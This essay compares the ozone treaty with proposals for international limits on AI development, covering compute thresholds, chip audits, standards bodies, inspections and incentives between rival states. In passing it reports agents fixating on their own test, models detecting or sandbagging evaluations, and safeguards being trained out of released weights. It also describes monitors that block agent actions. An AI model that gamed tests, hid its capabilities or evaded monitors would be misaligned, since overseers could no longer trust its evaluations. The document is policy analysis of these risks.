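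Chips have several features of a good control point. AI developers need them, only a few suppliers make them, and the large data centres that house them are hard to hide. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes that auditors compare the leading chip makers' production and sales records with the computing power that known projects declare. Auditors could also check satellite images and electricity use. Inspectors could work inside AI companies, which already keep logs of experiments and of the jobs that use the most computing power.

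Companies would worry about their trade secrets, as drug makers did when they opposed biological inspections. AI Frontiers argues that rival governments can already steal most of these secrets. Even if so, companies could still object to handing over secrets that rivals would otherwise have to work to steal. The inspections would also cover only declared laboratories, a limitation that mattered in Iraq, so chip records would have to reveal any large project a government had not declared.

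The more serious difficulty is that developers keep getting more capability from the same computation. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). McCandlish said that a 10²⁶ threshold would miss some capable models, and that relying on it alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June, according to a Chinese news report (IT之家, *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*).

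A lower threshold would work only for a time. Suppose developers need a third as much computation each year to reach a given capability. To keep catching the same models, a threshold would have to fall like this:

threshold after *t* years = 10²⁶ ÷ 3ᵗ

After two years it would be about 1.1 × 10²⁵, so Anthropic's tenfold reduction would make up for roughly two years of progress. Reviews every four years, as in the ozone treaty, would probably be too slow, because after four years at this rate, a model trained at a fixed limit would be as capable as one that had once needed 81 times as much computation. Amodei notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

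Each reduction also brings in smaller projects. At 10²⁵ operations, 2,500 of the chips in the example could do the work in the same 116 days, and inspectors would have many more data centres to watch. The ozone treaty weights each chemical according to fixed physical properties. The equivalent weight for a unit of computation would be the developer's efficiency, which keeps changing and which companies usually keep secret.

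Kaplan's disclosure started an argument about whether agreements based on computing power could still work. backslashN (2026), in the LessWrong discussion *backslashN's Shortform*, called it "really bad news" for them, because computing clusters too small to monitor may already be able to train dangerous models, or may soon be. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that this depends on how much computation the dangerous capabilities need. Kaplan's figure covers most of the year's Claude models, and the most capable may have used more. Nesov guessed that training Claude Fable 5.0, one of Anthropic's strongest models, took 3 × 10²⁶ operations. If developers have since become three times as efficient, training an equally good model would still take 10²⁶ operations. The numbers are an outsider's guesses, but the reasoning is sound. Counting chips can delay the spread of a capability until training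 becomes efficient enough to escape monitoring, and nobody knows how long that will take.

OpenAI has proposed a different control point. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and its "loss" measures how badly it does so. A lower loss means a better model, however much computation it took. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measures, and not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. A METR researcher quoted in Mowshowitz (2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*) thought this much better than using computation alone, because it captures gains in efficiency.

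Kaplan objects that loss leaves out the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and the developer rewards success. His figures for OpenAI's models appear in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

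A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the considerably more capable o3. Kaplan also expects that limiting only pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. The Hugging Face agents' focus on their own test makes this a concern. He prefers a combination of measures, including capability tests after training, external auditors working inside the companies, and a waiting period before a company uses a new model to build the next one.

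Capability tests measure something closer to the harm than chip counts do, but they come later, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Officials enforcing rules on oil pollution from ships faced a similar choice between checking tanks, which were easy to see, and monitoring discharges, which did the damage. Chip counts are probably more useful for showing inspectors where to look than for deciding which models are dangerous.

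### The search for a safer substitute

A refrigerant without chlorine still cools food, but AI's useful capabilities are much harder to separate from its dangerous ones. An agent that can find security flaws in its owner's software can also find them in other people's.

Narrow systems avoid much of this problem. A model that only predicts protein shapes cannot break into a computer network, though it could still help someone design a harmful molecule. AI Frontiers suggests that developers could keep training systems for medicine, or for writing software that comes with a mathematical proof of correctness, while holding back on general abilities. Such systems may be good enough for some users, but many customers want one model that can write code, read contracts and carry out a long project, and no set of narrow systems offers that.

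In 2025 Bengio and colleagues proposed a research plan for "Scientist AI", a system that would develop explanations of the world and answer questions with an estimate of how likely each answer is to be true. It would have no goals and take no actions, but it could check an AI agent's planned actions and block any that were too risky. Even if it works, it would be less useful to people who want a job done than to people who want answers. A user could also write a short program that repeatedly queries the system for the next step and carries it out, which would bring back much of the risk.

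Stronger safeguards come closest to a true substitute, because most users keep the same service. Anthropic monitors more than 30,000 research and engineering agents that work at the same time on its internal platform. Of more than a billion decisions, its live monitors blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in total, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). Monitoring on this scale therefore interrupts little work, but the figure does not show how many harmful actions the monitors missed. Safeguards also protect only the copies of a model that a company controls. Anyone who downloads the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can train the safeguards away.

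There is some evidence that capability and safety can improve together. On Anthropic's automated test for misaligned behaviour, where a lower score is better, its small Haiku 5.5 model scored 3.19 and its much larger Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. If that holds, companies might not have to choose between safety and capability. But Kaplan cautions that models have also become better at detecting when they are being tested, so part of the improvement may be limited to tests.

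An agreement is still possible without a substitute today, since the replacements for CFC refrigerants were also mostly unfinished in 1987. But AI researchers have only promising ideas, with no timeline comparable to DuPont's five-year estimate for turning the CFC replacements into products. Money and effort also indicate how close a substitute is. In one week of July 2026, Anthropic used 6 per cent of its research computing power for safety. Infobae notes that safety research usually needs less computing power than training a frontier model, so the share probably understates the effort. One week of data from one company is not enough to tell whether the share is growing.

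### Companies that ask for limits

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the American government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The signers included senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed its message. Around the same time, Amodei backed a global standards body. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, urged the United States to lead on shared international standards for frontier AI.

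The letter describes a prisoners' dilemma, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) points out. It says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). But it asks only for the means to slow development if that becomes necessary, and commits nobody to using them. "Pacing" can also mean very different things. According to Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, most signers want AI to progress at least as fast as the letter's opponents do, and object only to an extreme acceleration.

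Companies' sacrifices are better evidence than the commitments they sign. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must slow the improvement of their models. At the end of November, he announced that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next flagship model by at least six weeks and moved dozens of engineers to safety and security work. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) explains that the company will lose less than six weeks of progress because smaller experiments continued.

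This is a real loss, but a small one compared with the speed-up that METR found. If Anthropic had stopped all development for six weeks and then worked at twice the previous year's pace for the remaining 46, it would still have done as much as in 92 weeks at the old pace. The company had also raised $81.3 billion from new shareholders that month, which gives it more reason to keep growing.

Like DuPont in 1986, AI companies have some reason to fear rules that would not bind their competitors. Several US states have passed AI safety laws, and the International Chamber of Commerce warns that differing national standards already raise costs. But the federal government has encouraged AI companies to regulate themselves, so they face much less legal pressure than DuPont did. They also have no safer substitute to sell at a higher price.

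Critics suspect another commercial motive, which is to keep out smaller rivals through strict rules. Anthropic's proposal for a lower computing threshold partly addresses this suspicion. McCandlish says the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most developers, because efficient training has kept many Claude models below the higher one. But Anthropic would give up less than this suggests. If rivals need more computation to build equally capable models, the higher threshold already covers their models, and the lower one would only remove Anthropic's advantage.

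The industry is also divided. Shortly before the July letter, other technology companies signed one defending open-weight models, which anyone can download and change. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that Anthropic was conspicuously absent from the signatories. Anthropic responded a few days later, warning of misuse and of authoritarian governments having powerful AI, but said it had never sought a ban on open weights. Any rule that makes developers responsible for safeguards after release threatens a business that gives its weights away. Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, a joint safety pledge of November 2026.

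Companies that agree to inspection in principle may still resist it. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Mowshowitz reports that the evaluators have received less than that, because the companies have intellectual property to protect. He also doubts that anyone could write a rule on risk reports that a determined company would find hard to game. Some of the leading AI companies have taken a different position from the rest of their industry, as DuPont did, but their customers can get a similar product from a less careful rival.

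### Rivals and countries without a frontier lab

Whether two rival governments face a prisoners' dilemma depends on how dangerous they think AI is. Suppose that a country that races ahead gains 4 and its rival loses 4, and that each country that races also raises the chance of a catastrophe in which each would lose 100. If racing adds one percentage point to that chance, the racer's expected loss from the added risk is 1, so each country does better to race whatever the other does. When both race, each ends with 4 − 4 − 2 = −2, although each would have had 0 if neither had raced. If racing adds five percentage points, the expected loss of 5 exceeds the gain of 4, so each country does better to hold back even if the other races.

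Experts who disagree about the size of the risk therefore also disagree about which game the two countries are playing. AI Frontiers leans towards the second version, arguing that rogue agents, terrorism and mass unemployment would hurt the United States and China wherever the AI came from. Dasdan argues for the first, and points to the war in Ukraine, where both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years despite talks on governing such weapons. The comparison is weak because armies already at war have much less reason for restraint than governments at peace, but it does show how quickly a useful military technology can spread once one side has it.

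Many American officials fear that China would overtake the United States if it slowed down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American ones. They save time by training on the outputs of American models and copying methods that have already worked. If American companies delayed each new model by another six months, Chinese developers would have to wait about six months longer to learn from it, so the gap might hardly change. The United States might therefore be able to slow down without an agreement. However, delaying releases would not slow what companies build and use internally, and some of the 2026 incidents happened in tests before release. Limiting development itself would use up some of the lead, though probably not all of it, according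 to ChinaTalk.

Even a comfortable lead in AI may not make it politically possible for the United States to slow down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes conversations in Washington in which several people said the country needed to be further ahead first, but nobody could say how far. If people always want a larger lead, no evidence about its current size will settle whether to slow down.

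In a small step toward cooperation, the White House announced in September 2026 that the United States and China would set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. This is closer to a coordination game, since neither side gains by misunderstanding an accident. Limits on development would be harder to achieve. Amodei wants the United States to seek cooperation with China while keeping its controls on chip exports. Restricting trade in chips could encourage countries to join an agreement, as restricting trade in CFCs did for the ozone treaty, because every country that wants advanced AI needs chips. But a trade restriction gives a country a reason to join only if joining would lift it. China is already under the chip controls, so it would have little to gain from joining if they stayed in place regardless.

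Most countries have no frontier developer, so limits on training would cost them little directly. In Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's terms, they should be pushers or bystanders. Nearly two-thirds of the leaders who spoke at the UN General Assembly in September 2026 mentioned AI, and more than 30 countries issued a declaration calling for it to stay under human control. Regroup Playbook lists other proposals, from a UN convention to compulsory testing, which suggests wide interest but no common plan. Countries without a frontier developer also want to use AI, and they may suspect that others support limits in order to keep the best systems for themselves. India and China had a similar complaint about CFCs, and the ozone treaty addressed it by offering money and longer deadlines. The equivalent for AI would be access to models or computing power, which export controls restrict.

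### Ozone, climate and AI compared

The rough ratings below show how far each condition favours an agreement. The last column gives the best argument that the rating for AI is wrong.

| Condition | Ozone, 1987–1990 | Climate | AI, late 2026 | Strongest dissent on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the risk | Fairly strong: experts agreed on the long-term danger before they could explain the hole | Strong: the causes and direction are clear | Weak: experts disagree on whether loss of control is plausible, and no danger point is known | Governments cut CFCs before they had proof, and the 2026 incidents are failures that have already happened |
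| Control point | Strong: few factories, and each chemical has a fixed weight | Mixed: fuel sales are easy to count, but the sources are everywhere | Mixed: chips are countable, but efficiency gains erode any threshold | backslashN: dangerous models may already need too little computation to monitor |
| Substitutes | Mixed, then strong: candidates existed and companies developed them quickly | Weak in 1997, much stronger now for electricity | Weak: narrow systems replace only some uses, and safeguards are unreliable | Amodei: careful engineering can make general models safe enough, so users need no other product |
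| Industry | Mixed, then favourable: the largest producer changed sides | Unfavourable: fossil fuel producers stand to lose their main business | Mixed: some leading companies ask for common limits, while all keep competing | Mowshowitz: the companies' commitments lack teeth, so their support is worth little |
| State interests | Favourable: the United States gained even by acting alone | Unfavourable: large exporters lose, and others can free ride | Unfavourable: the leading powers are rivals and AI has military value | ChinaTalk: the United States could slow down alone and probably keep its lead |

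## Proposed AI agreements tested against the evidence

The people who draft AI agreements cannot make experts agree or supply a safer substitute for general-purpose models. They can choose which countries start, what the rules limit, how a breach would come to light and what would follow. Five designs cover most of the choices:

| Design | Who starts | What it limits | How breaches come to light | What follows |
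|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certification of states | A group of willing states | Unlicensed large models and data centres | An international body audits each state's laws and regulator | Members stop trading AI products and chips with uncertified states |
| Standards body | States that agree to it at a summit | Practices that its standards forbid | Reviews of published laws, plus data from computing providers | Public listing, then limits on trade |
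| Conditional treaty | States, through a network of AI safety institutes | Large models that audits find too risky | Audits of models, security and management | The institutes order a pause |
| Ban on superintelligence | The United States and China | Training above a fixed size, and some research | Chip tracking, inspections, intelligence and whistleblowers | Sanctions, and disruption of the project if necessary |
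| Full-access inspection | The United States and China | Whatever the two governments agree | Inspectors work inside the companies | No agreed penalty |

### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. To qualify, a country would have to license models trained with more than about 10²⁴ operations, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. The country's own regulator would oversee the companies, so foreign inspectors would not see their secrets. A small country without a capable regulator could ask the organisation to monitor companies on its behalf.

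Aviation already works much like this. A United Nations agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), audits how well each country oversees its airlines and publishes the results. ICAO cannot ground a plane, but if the American aviation authority finds that a country falls short of ICAO's standards, it can bar that country's airlines from the United States.

Members of the AI organisation would likewise refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified countries, or to sell chips to those countries. A country that did not write these refusals into law would lose its own certificate and risk facing the same restrictions. This would discourage governments from leaving punishment to others, as they are tempted to do in most agreements.

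Trager and colleagues cite the review of 224 treaty studies as evidence that agreements with a trade component are much more likely to work. The review supports this less directly than they suggest. It found that treaties about trade and finance worked, and separately that penalties were associated with better results in treaties on other subjects. Neither finding shows what happens when negotiators add trade limits to a safety treaty. The ozone treaty is a better precedent, though it is only one case.

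### How the Financial Action Task Force works

Trager (2026), writing in Foreign Affairs, sees little hope at present of a binding treaty on the pace of AI. He instead proposes a standards body that governments could build within months, modeled mainly on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. Leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, created the task force in 1989 without a treaty, through a short paragraph in a summit declaration.

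The Financial Action Task Force has 40 recommendations, and more than 200 countries and territories have promised to follow them, according to RUSI's *FATF Has Declared War on Fraud* (2026). Countries periodically assess one another. The assessors check whether a country has passed the right laws, then use 11 expected outcomes to grade how well those laws work.

A country with serious gaps goes on the "grey list" if it agrees to a plan to fix them. The "blacklist" is for worse cases, and in October 2026 it held Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) explains that the task force calls for countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, but so far only extra checks on business with Myanmar. Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Monaco left the grey list the same month, after they finished their plans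 and assessors confirmed this in visits.

Many banks pull back from grey-listed countries, even though the task force does not ask them to apply extra checks to every customer from those countries. Trager argues that leaving is often simpler than checking, because a bank that mishandles a risky customer could face billions in fines and lose the relationships it needs to clear dollars. If so, governments don't have to organise a joint penalty each time, and there is much less room to free ride.

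Estimates of the damage from listing vary. White & Case's *The Economic Impact of FATF Grey-Listing* summarises one study in which payments into listed countries fell by up to 10 per cent, and another in which banks' cross-border liabilities fell by about 16 per cent. Basel Institute on Governance (2025) cites an IMF paper that put the average fall in capital inflows at 7.6 per cent of national income. *Estimating Money Launderings Costs* (2024) found that blacklisting lowered income per person in some countries. It also found that banks suffered no financial losses after news that investigators had linked them to laundering. This counts against Trager's explanation, because the news should have caused losses if investors expected ruinous fines. Still, a government that fears being listed may pass new laws whether or not the fear is justified.

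### Whether laundering falls

Grey-listing seems to change laws. Maslen (2023), writing for the campaign group Transparency International, reports that it has led to successful reforms even though it carries no official sanctions.

Evidence that the rules reduce money laundering is much weaker. Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025) note how little research there is on whether the rules work. The estimates they cite suggest that authorities intercept between 0.1 and 1.1 per cent of illicit funds. They point out that these estimates leave out deterrence, meaning crimes that people never attempt and money that becomes costlier to hide. Nobody has a good estimate of how much laundering there would be without the rules.

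In October the task force's president said that its assessors had rated 84 per cent of outcomes in the least developed countries as having low effectiveness, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. Many governments have apparently passed the laws without being able to apply them. The task force is therefore good evidence that a body without a treaty can get laws passed in most of the world, but not that the underlying problem then shrinks.

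It is also doubtful whether the lists reach powerful countries. Afronomicslaw observes that the task force has never listed Singapore, Hong Kong, Luxembourg or Japan, though they are among the largest suppliers of financial secrecy. This does not prove favouritism, since a country can protect secrecy in tax matters and still meet the rules on money laundering. The task force does assess its strongest members, and it plans to publish a new evaluation of the United States in December 2026. But it would find it much harder to ask the world's banks to treat the United States as a risk than to publish criticism of it.

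In Trager's version for AI, members would agree on safety standards and write them into national law. The standards might require outside testing, forbid models that pose serious biological risks, and allow AI to develop its own successors only under strict human oversight. The laws would be public, so the body could check whether American companies have to report incidents without sending inspectors to the United States. Companies that supply computing power would provide data on what developers do in practice.

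Members could refuse AI services from countries that regulate AI badly and withhold what those countries need to build their own. The Netherlands makes the most advanced chip-making machines, Germany makes the optical equipment, and South Korea makes the memory. Trager thinks the United States and China would probably join, especially if their trading partners did.

The comparison is weakest on the role of the banks. A bank avoids a listed country because dealing with it could get the bank into trouble. A hospital that buys an American AI model has no similar reason to care about American law. Governments would have to create that reason, for example by making buyers liable for harm caused by models from listed countries.

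### Pausing after a failed audit

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that would require developers above a computing threshold to accept audits of their models, security and management. Its strictest measure would be a pause, which a network of national AI safety institutes could order only if it judged the risk unacceptable. Governments that doubt the danger might be more willing to sign this than a treaty with a fixed limit, because they would give up little unless the audits found a problem.

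The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set the main threshold at between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ operations. The 25,000 chips in the earlier training example would reach the lowest threshold in 100 seconds and the highest in about 12 days. The choice of threshold therefore determines whether the treaty covers a handful of projects or many.

The audit is the weak part of the conditional treaty. Scholefield and colleagues quote Britain's AI safety institute as accepting that tests cannot yet certify a system as safe, so the treaty has to settle who bears the burden of proof. If auditors must show that a model is dangerous, one that hides its abilities during tests will pass. But no developer can yet show convincingly that a model is safe, so requiring developers to do so would turn the treaty into a ban on everything above the threshold.

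### Banning superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes an immediate ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a threshold that several existing models already exceed. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would require approval, and people could keep using today's AI systems. The United States and China would lead the coalition and press other countries to join, with sanctions where necessary.

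Under the proposed agreement, nobody could keep more than 16 advanced chips, together worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second per chip, 16 chips would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations. But if the computation needed to train an equally capable model fell by two-thirds each year, after three years the same chips could match a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today in about 67 days.

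Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research into better algorithms as well. This is probably the hardest rule to enforce, because a new training method may be a few pages of text and inspectors would have to judge a researcher's intent. Sceptics of biological inspections raised the same problem about intent. The plan relies on interviews and whistleblowers to find such work.

The ban also depends more than any other design on how large governments believe the risk is. In the earlier example of two rivals, each country does better to hold back once its own racing adds more than four percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe. Scher and colleagues say many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10 per cent. If racing by two countries accounted for all of that, each would add five points, so both would want to stop. Two governments that shared this view would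 have little reason to cheat, but governments that put the risk at 1 per cent would not sign. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for the agreement does not exist.

### Putting inspectors inside the companies

AI Frontiers argues that verification does not have to wait for better technology, because the United States and China could send inspectors into each other's AI companies. The inspectors could read internal messages, work records and code, question employees and watch how the company used its chips, but would have no power to change anything. They could check fairly detailed rules, such as a limit on how long AI agents may work unsupervised or a requirement that a data centre only run models, not train them.

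Inspecting companies' code and records deals with efficiency gains better than counting chips does, because inspectors would see the new methods themselves. AI Frontiers cites the precedent of American and Russian inspectors counting warheads at each other's bases. This is less reassuring, because counting warheads reveals little about how to build them, whereas an inspector who reads a company's code learns how to build its model. AI Frontiers also suggests that AI agents could help search the company's records, but inspectors would then be relying on systems much like those they were there to check.

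Inspection would also not provide a penalty for breaking the agreement. AI Frontiers suggests that if one country withdrew access, the other could slow that country's AI projects through export controls, sabotage of suppliers or cyberattacks. Governments can do these things without an agreement, and sabotage could start the kind of conflict that the inspections were meant to avoid. When Russia stopped inspections under New START, the United States had no way to make it resume them.

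### Terms for leaving

Most draft agreements cover how limits would start in more detail than how they would end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) compares eight cases, including the nuclear, biological, climate and ozone treaties. None of the eight sets conditions for the parties to declare the goal met. Their provisions for ending mostly cover a country that wants to leave early.

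Finke recommends that limits on AI training last five years while a new organisation works out when it would be safe to relax them. If the parties could not agree on the organisation's conditions by then, they could extend the limits for two years or let them end. A country could leave sooner on four months' notice by citing extraordinary events. Finke chose four months because the fastest-built frontier data centre took about that long, so members would have time to respond if an outsider started building one. If no outsider could realistically catch up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause. International law normally does not let a country leave a treaty that has no such clause.

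Letting the limits expire after five years might persuade a doubtful government to sign, but it favours whoever wants them to end, because a country that opposed them would only have to block an extension until then. Finke suggests letting a subset of the parties decide, which would help. The ozone treaty has a safer default, because its limits stay in force unless members change them. Finke also warns that developers who expected the limits to lapse could spend the last months preparing for a burst of training.

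A ban on withdrawal may matter less than it seems. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Many governments still regard it as a member in breach, but that has not brought it back. The consequences a state faces for leaving probably matter more than whether leaving is legal.

That cost depends on which other countries stay. Trager and colleagues warn that the departure of a major market could set off a cascade, and the ten-country trade example shows how. If one country leaves, each of the remaining nine still gets 5 by staying and 4 by leaving. If two leave, the remaining eight do equally well by staying or leaving. If three leave, each of the remaining seven gets 2 by staying and 3 by leaving, so the treaty collapses. The countries in the example are identical, but in AI the departure of the United States alone might have the same effect as three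 departures in the example.

### What governments have put forward

Governments are still a long way from any of these designs. At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, Türkiye proposed a UN convention on AI and Singapore a framework convention, which would set general aims first and leave detailed rules for later. Britain suggested global principles. Germany and Singapore wanted compulsory testing and incident reports, and Austria wanted an agreement on autonomous weapons. Regroup Playbook lists these proposals and reports that the declaration on human control led by Finland and Norway asked countries to explore whether a new AI institution is needed.

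On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026).

Two weeks earlier, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) notes that the text sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. A company that decides testing is not appropriate can skip it without breaking its promise, so a good compliance record would mean little. The shared alerts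 are more useful, because a company that hears early about another's accident can protect itself.

The next large summit is in Geneva in June 2027. *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (LaForge and Orr, 2026) proposes that countries such as India, Japan and Brazil, together with EU members, arrive with a common position. These countries could require AI companies to accept pre-release testing and independent audits as a condition of entering their combined markets.

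China has proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), written by a largely Chinese group with a co-leader from the University of Cambridge, favours a system centred on the United Nations and criticises export controls, on which Trager's plan relies, as zero-sum thinking. In *How the US and China Can Cooperate to Reduce Urgent AI Risks* (2026), MacCarthy and Schonander advise the two governments to leave export controls out of their safety talks and exchange testing methods instead. Leaving out export controls would make the talks easier to hold but would also set aside the strongest incentive either side has to offer.

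### Whether old treaties are any guide

Critics say that comparisons with nuclear weapons mislead. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that states ran nuclear programmes at facilities others could identify, while private companies build AI on commercial equipment spread around the world. It recommends finance as a better model. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history and argues that even a dissimilar precedent can be useful because it can show what is likely to fail.

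The Baruch Plan was an early American proposal to put dangerous nuclear work under international control. According to one of the works Hatz reviewed, the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. China could see a limit on AI training the same way if American controls on chip exports stayed in place.

Another weakness of the ozone comparison is that AI is developing much faster than the ozone layer was thinning. Finke notes that governments in Vienna at first committed only to research because they were not certain enough to agree on specific measures. Given AI's pace, Finke keeps the two-step approach but reverses the order, so that limits on AI would come first and research would determine when to lift them.

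Regroup Playbook suggests aviation as a better guide. The negotiators who designed ICAO in 1944 could not settle who would fly which routes, so they left that to deals between pairs of countries and agreed on weather reports, pilot licences and air traffic control. But aviation safety is largely a coordination game, because nobody gains from a plane crash or an incompatible radio. A government that thinks it can win an AI race has more to gain by holding out. Near-miss reporting is the aviation practice most likely to carry over to AI. It works partly because pilots and airlines know that regulators will not punish honest mistakes.

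### Leverage and speed

A more serious objection is that nobody has enough leverage over the leading states. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* accepts nuclear arms control as a model for rules but not for enforcement. It points out that China did not stop when the United States restricted its access to advanced chips. Within a year, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making Huawei phone chips that the controls should have prevented. The article recommends rules that each country would want to follow whatever its rivals did, such as human approval for lethal force and crisis hotlines. These rules seem achievable, but they would not limit how capable the models become.

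Trager answers that the supply chain runs through many countries, and that the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan could together withhold more than the United States can alone. The SMIC case is consistent with this, since a country that makes some good chips may still need foreign machines to make the best ones in quantity. But it suggests that such pressure weakens over time, because the target has a strong reason to build its own supply. Further restrictions, like the existing chip controls, would give China a reason to join only if joining lifted them.

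Others object that treaties take too long. ICAO came into being more than two years after the Chicago conference, and the Montreal Protocol followed the Vienna meeting by two and a half years, so meeting Guterres's deadline would be fast by comparison. Trager replies that a standards body needs no ratification, and that the Financial Action Task Force adopted rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the attacks of September 2001. This is good evidence that such a body can write rules quickly, but weaker evidence that it can get results, since after 37 years most poor countries still cannot apply the task force's standards well.

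### Where a standards body would probably fail first

Trager's standards body is the design closest to what governments have already accepted, so it is worth testing against each condition.

Governments could found an international AI body even if they disagreed about the risk. A country that doubts AI could escape human control may still want to hear about accidents and keep AI from helping people make biological weapons. But the disagreement would affect the body's standards. Members would find it easy to require incident reports and much harder to decide when a company must stop training a model, so the body would probably begin with rules that require little change.

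The control point would be national law, which is easy to observe but only indirectly connected to the danger. A country could require outside testing but appoint a regulator with too few staff to notice when companies skipped it. Data from computing providers would help to find large training runs, but would help less as training becomes more efficient. The body could survive this weakness for years, as the Financial Action Task Force has.

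Industry would be divided. Companies that already test their models could support common standards, particularly if these replaced differing national ones. Developers who give their models away would resist any duty to control them after release.

The design would probably first fail when the body had to list or threaten the United States. American companies make many of the best models, and no other country offers a full replacement. Under the ozone treaty's trade ban, by contrast, members made nearly all of the chemicals and outsiders needed to buy them. Suppose that American models are worth 5 to each of ten members, and that American companies earn 1 from each member. If the members refused the models, they would lose 50 and the United States would lose 10, so nobody would believe the threat. If a certified country offered a model worth 4 to each member, the members would lose only 10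 by refusing the American ones. For this design, the most important substitute is therefore a competitive model from a country that follows the rules, even if that model is no safer.

Without such a model, members would probably list weak countries and spare strong ones, as the Financial Action Task Force seems to do. China would then have little reason to accept a bad grade, and the pressure would fall mainly on countries without frontier developers, even though they contribute least to the risk.

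Companies might prevent this. Certification covers whole countries, so if the United States failed to qualify, even careful American developers would lose foreign customers. That risk would give them a commercial reason to lobby for stricter American law, as chemical companies lobbied for the Chemical Weapons Convention to protect their trade. But the chemical companies believed that other countries would carry out the treaty's trade restrictions. AI companies would have to believe that Europe, India and Japan were ready to do without American models.
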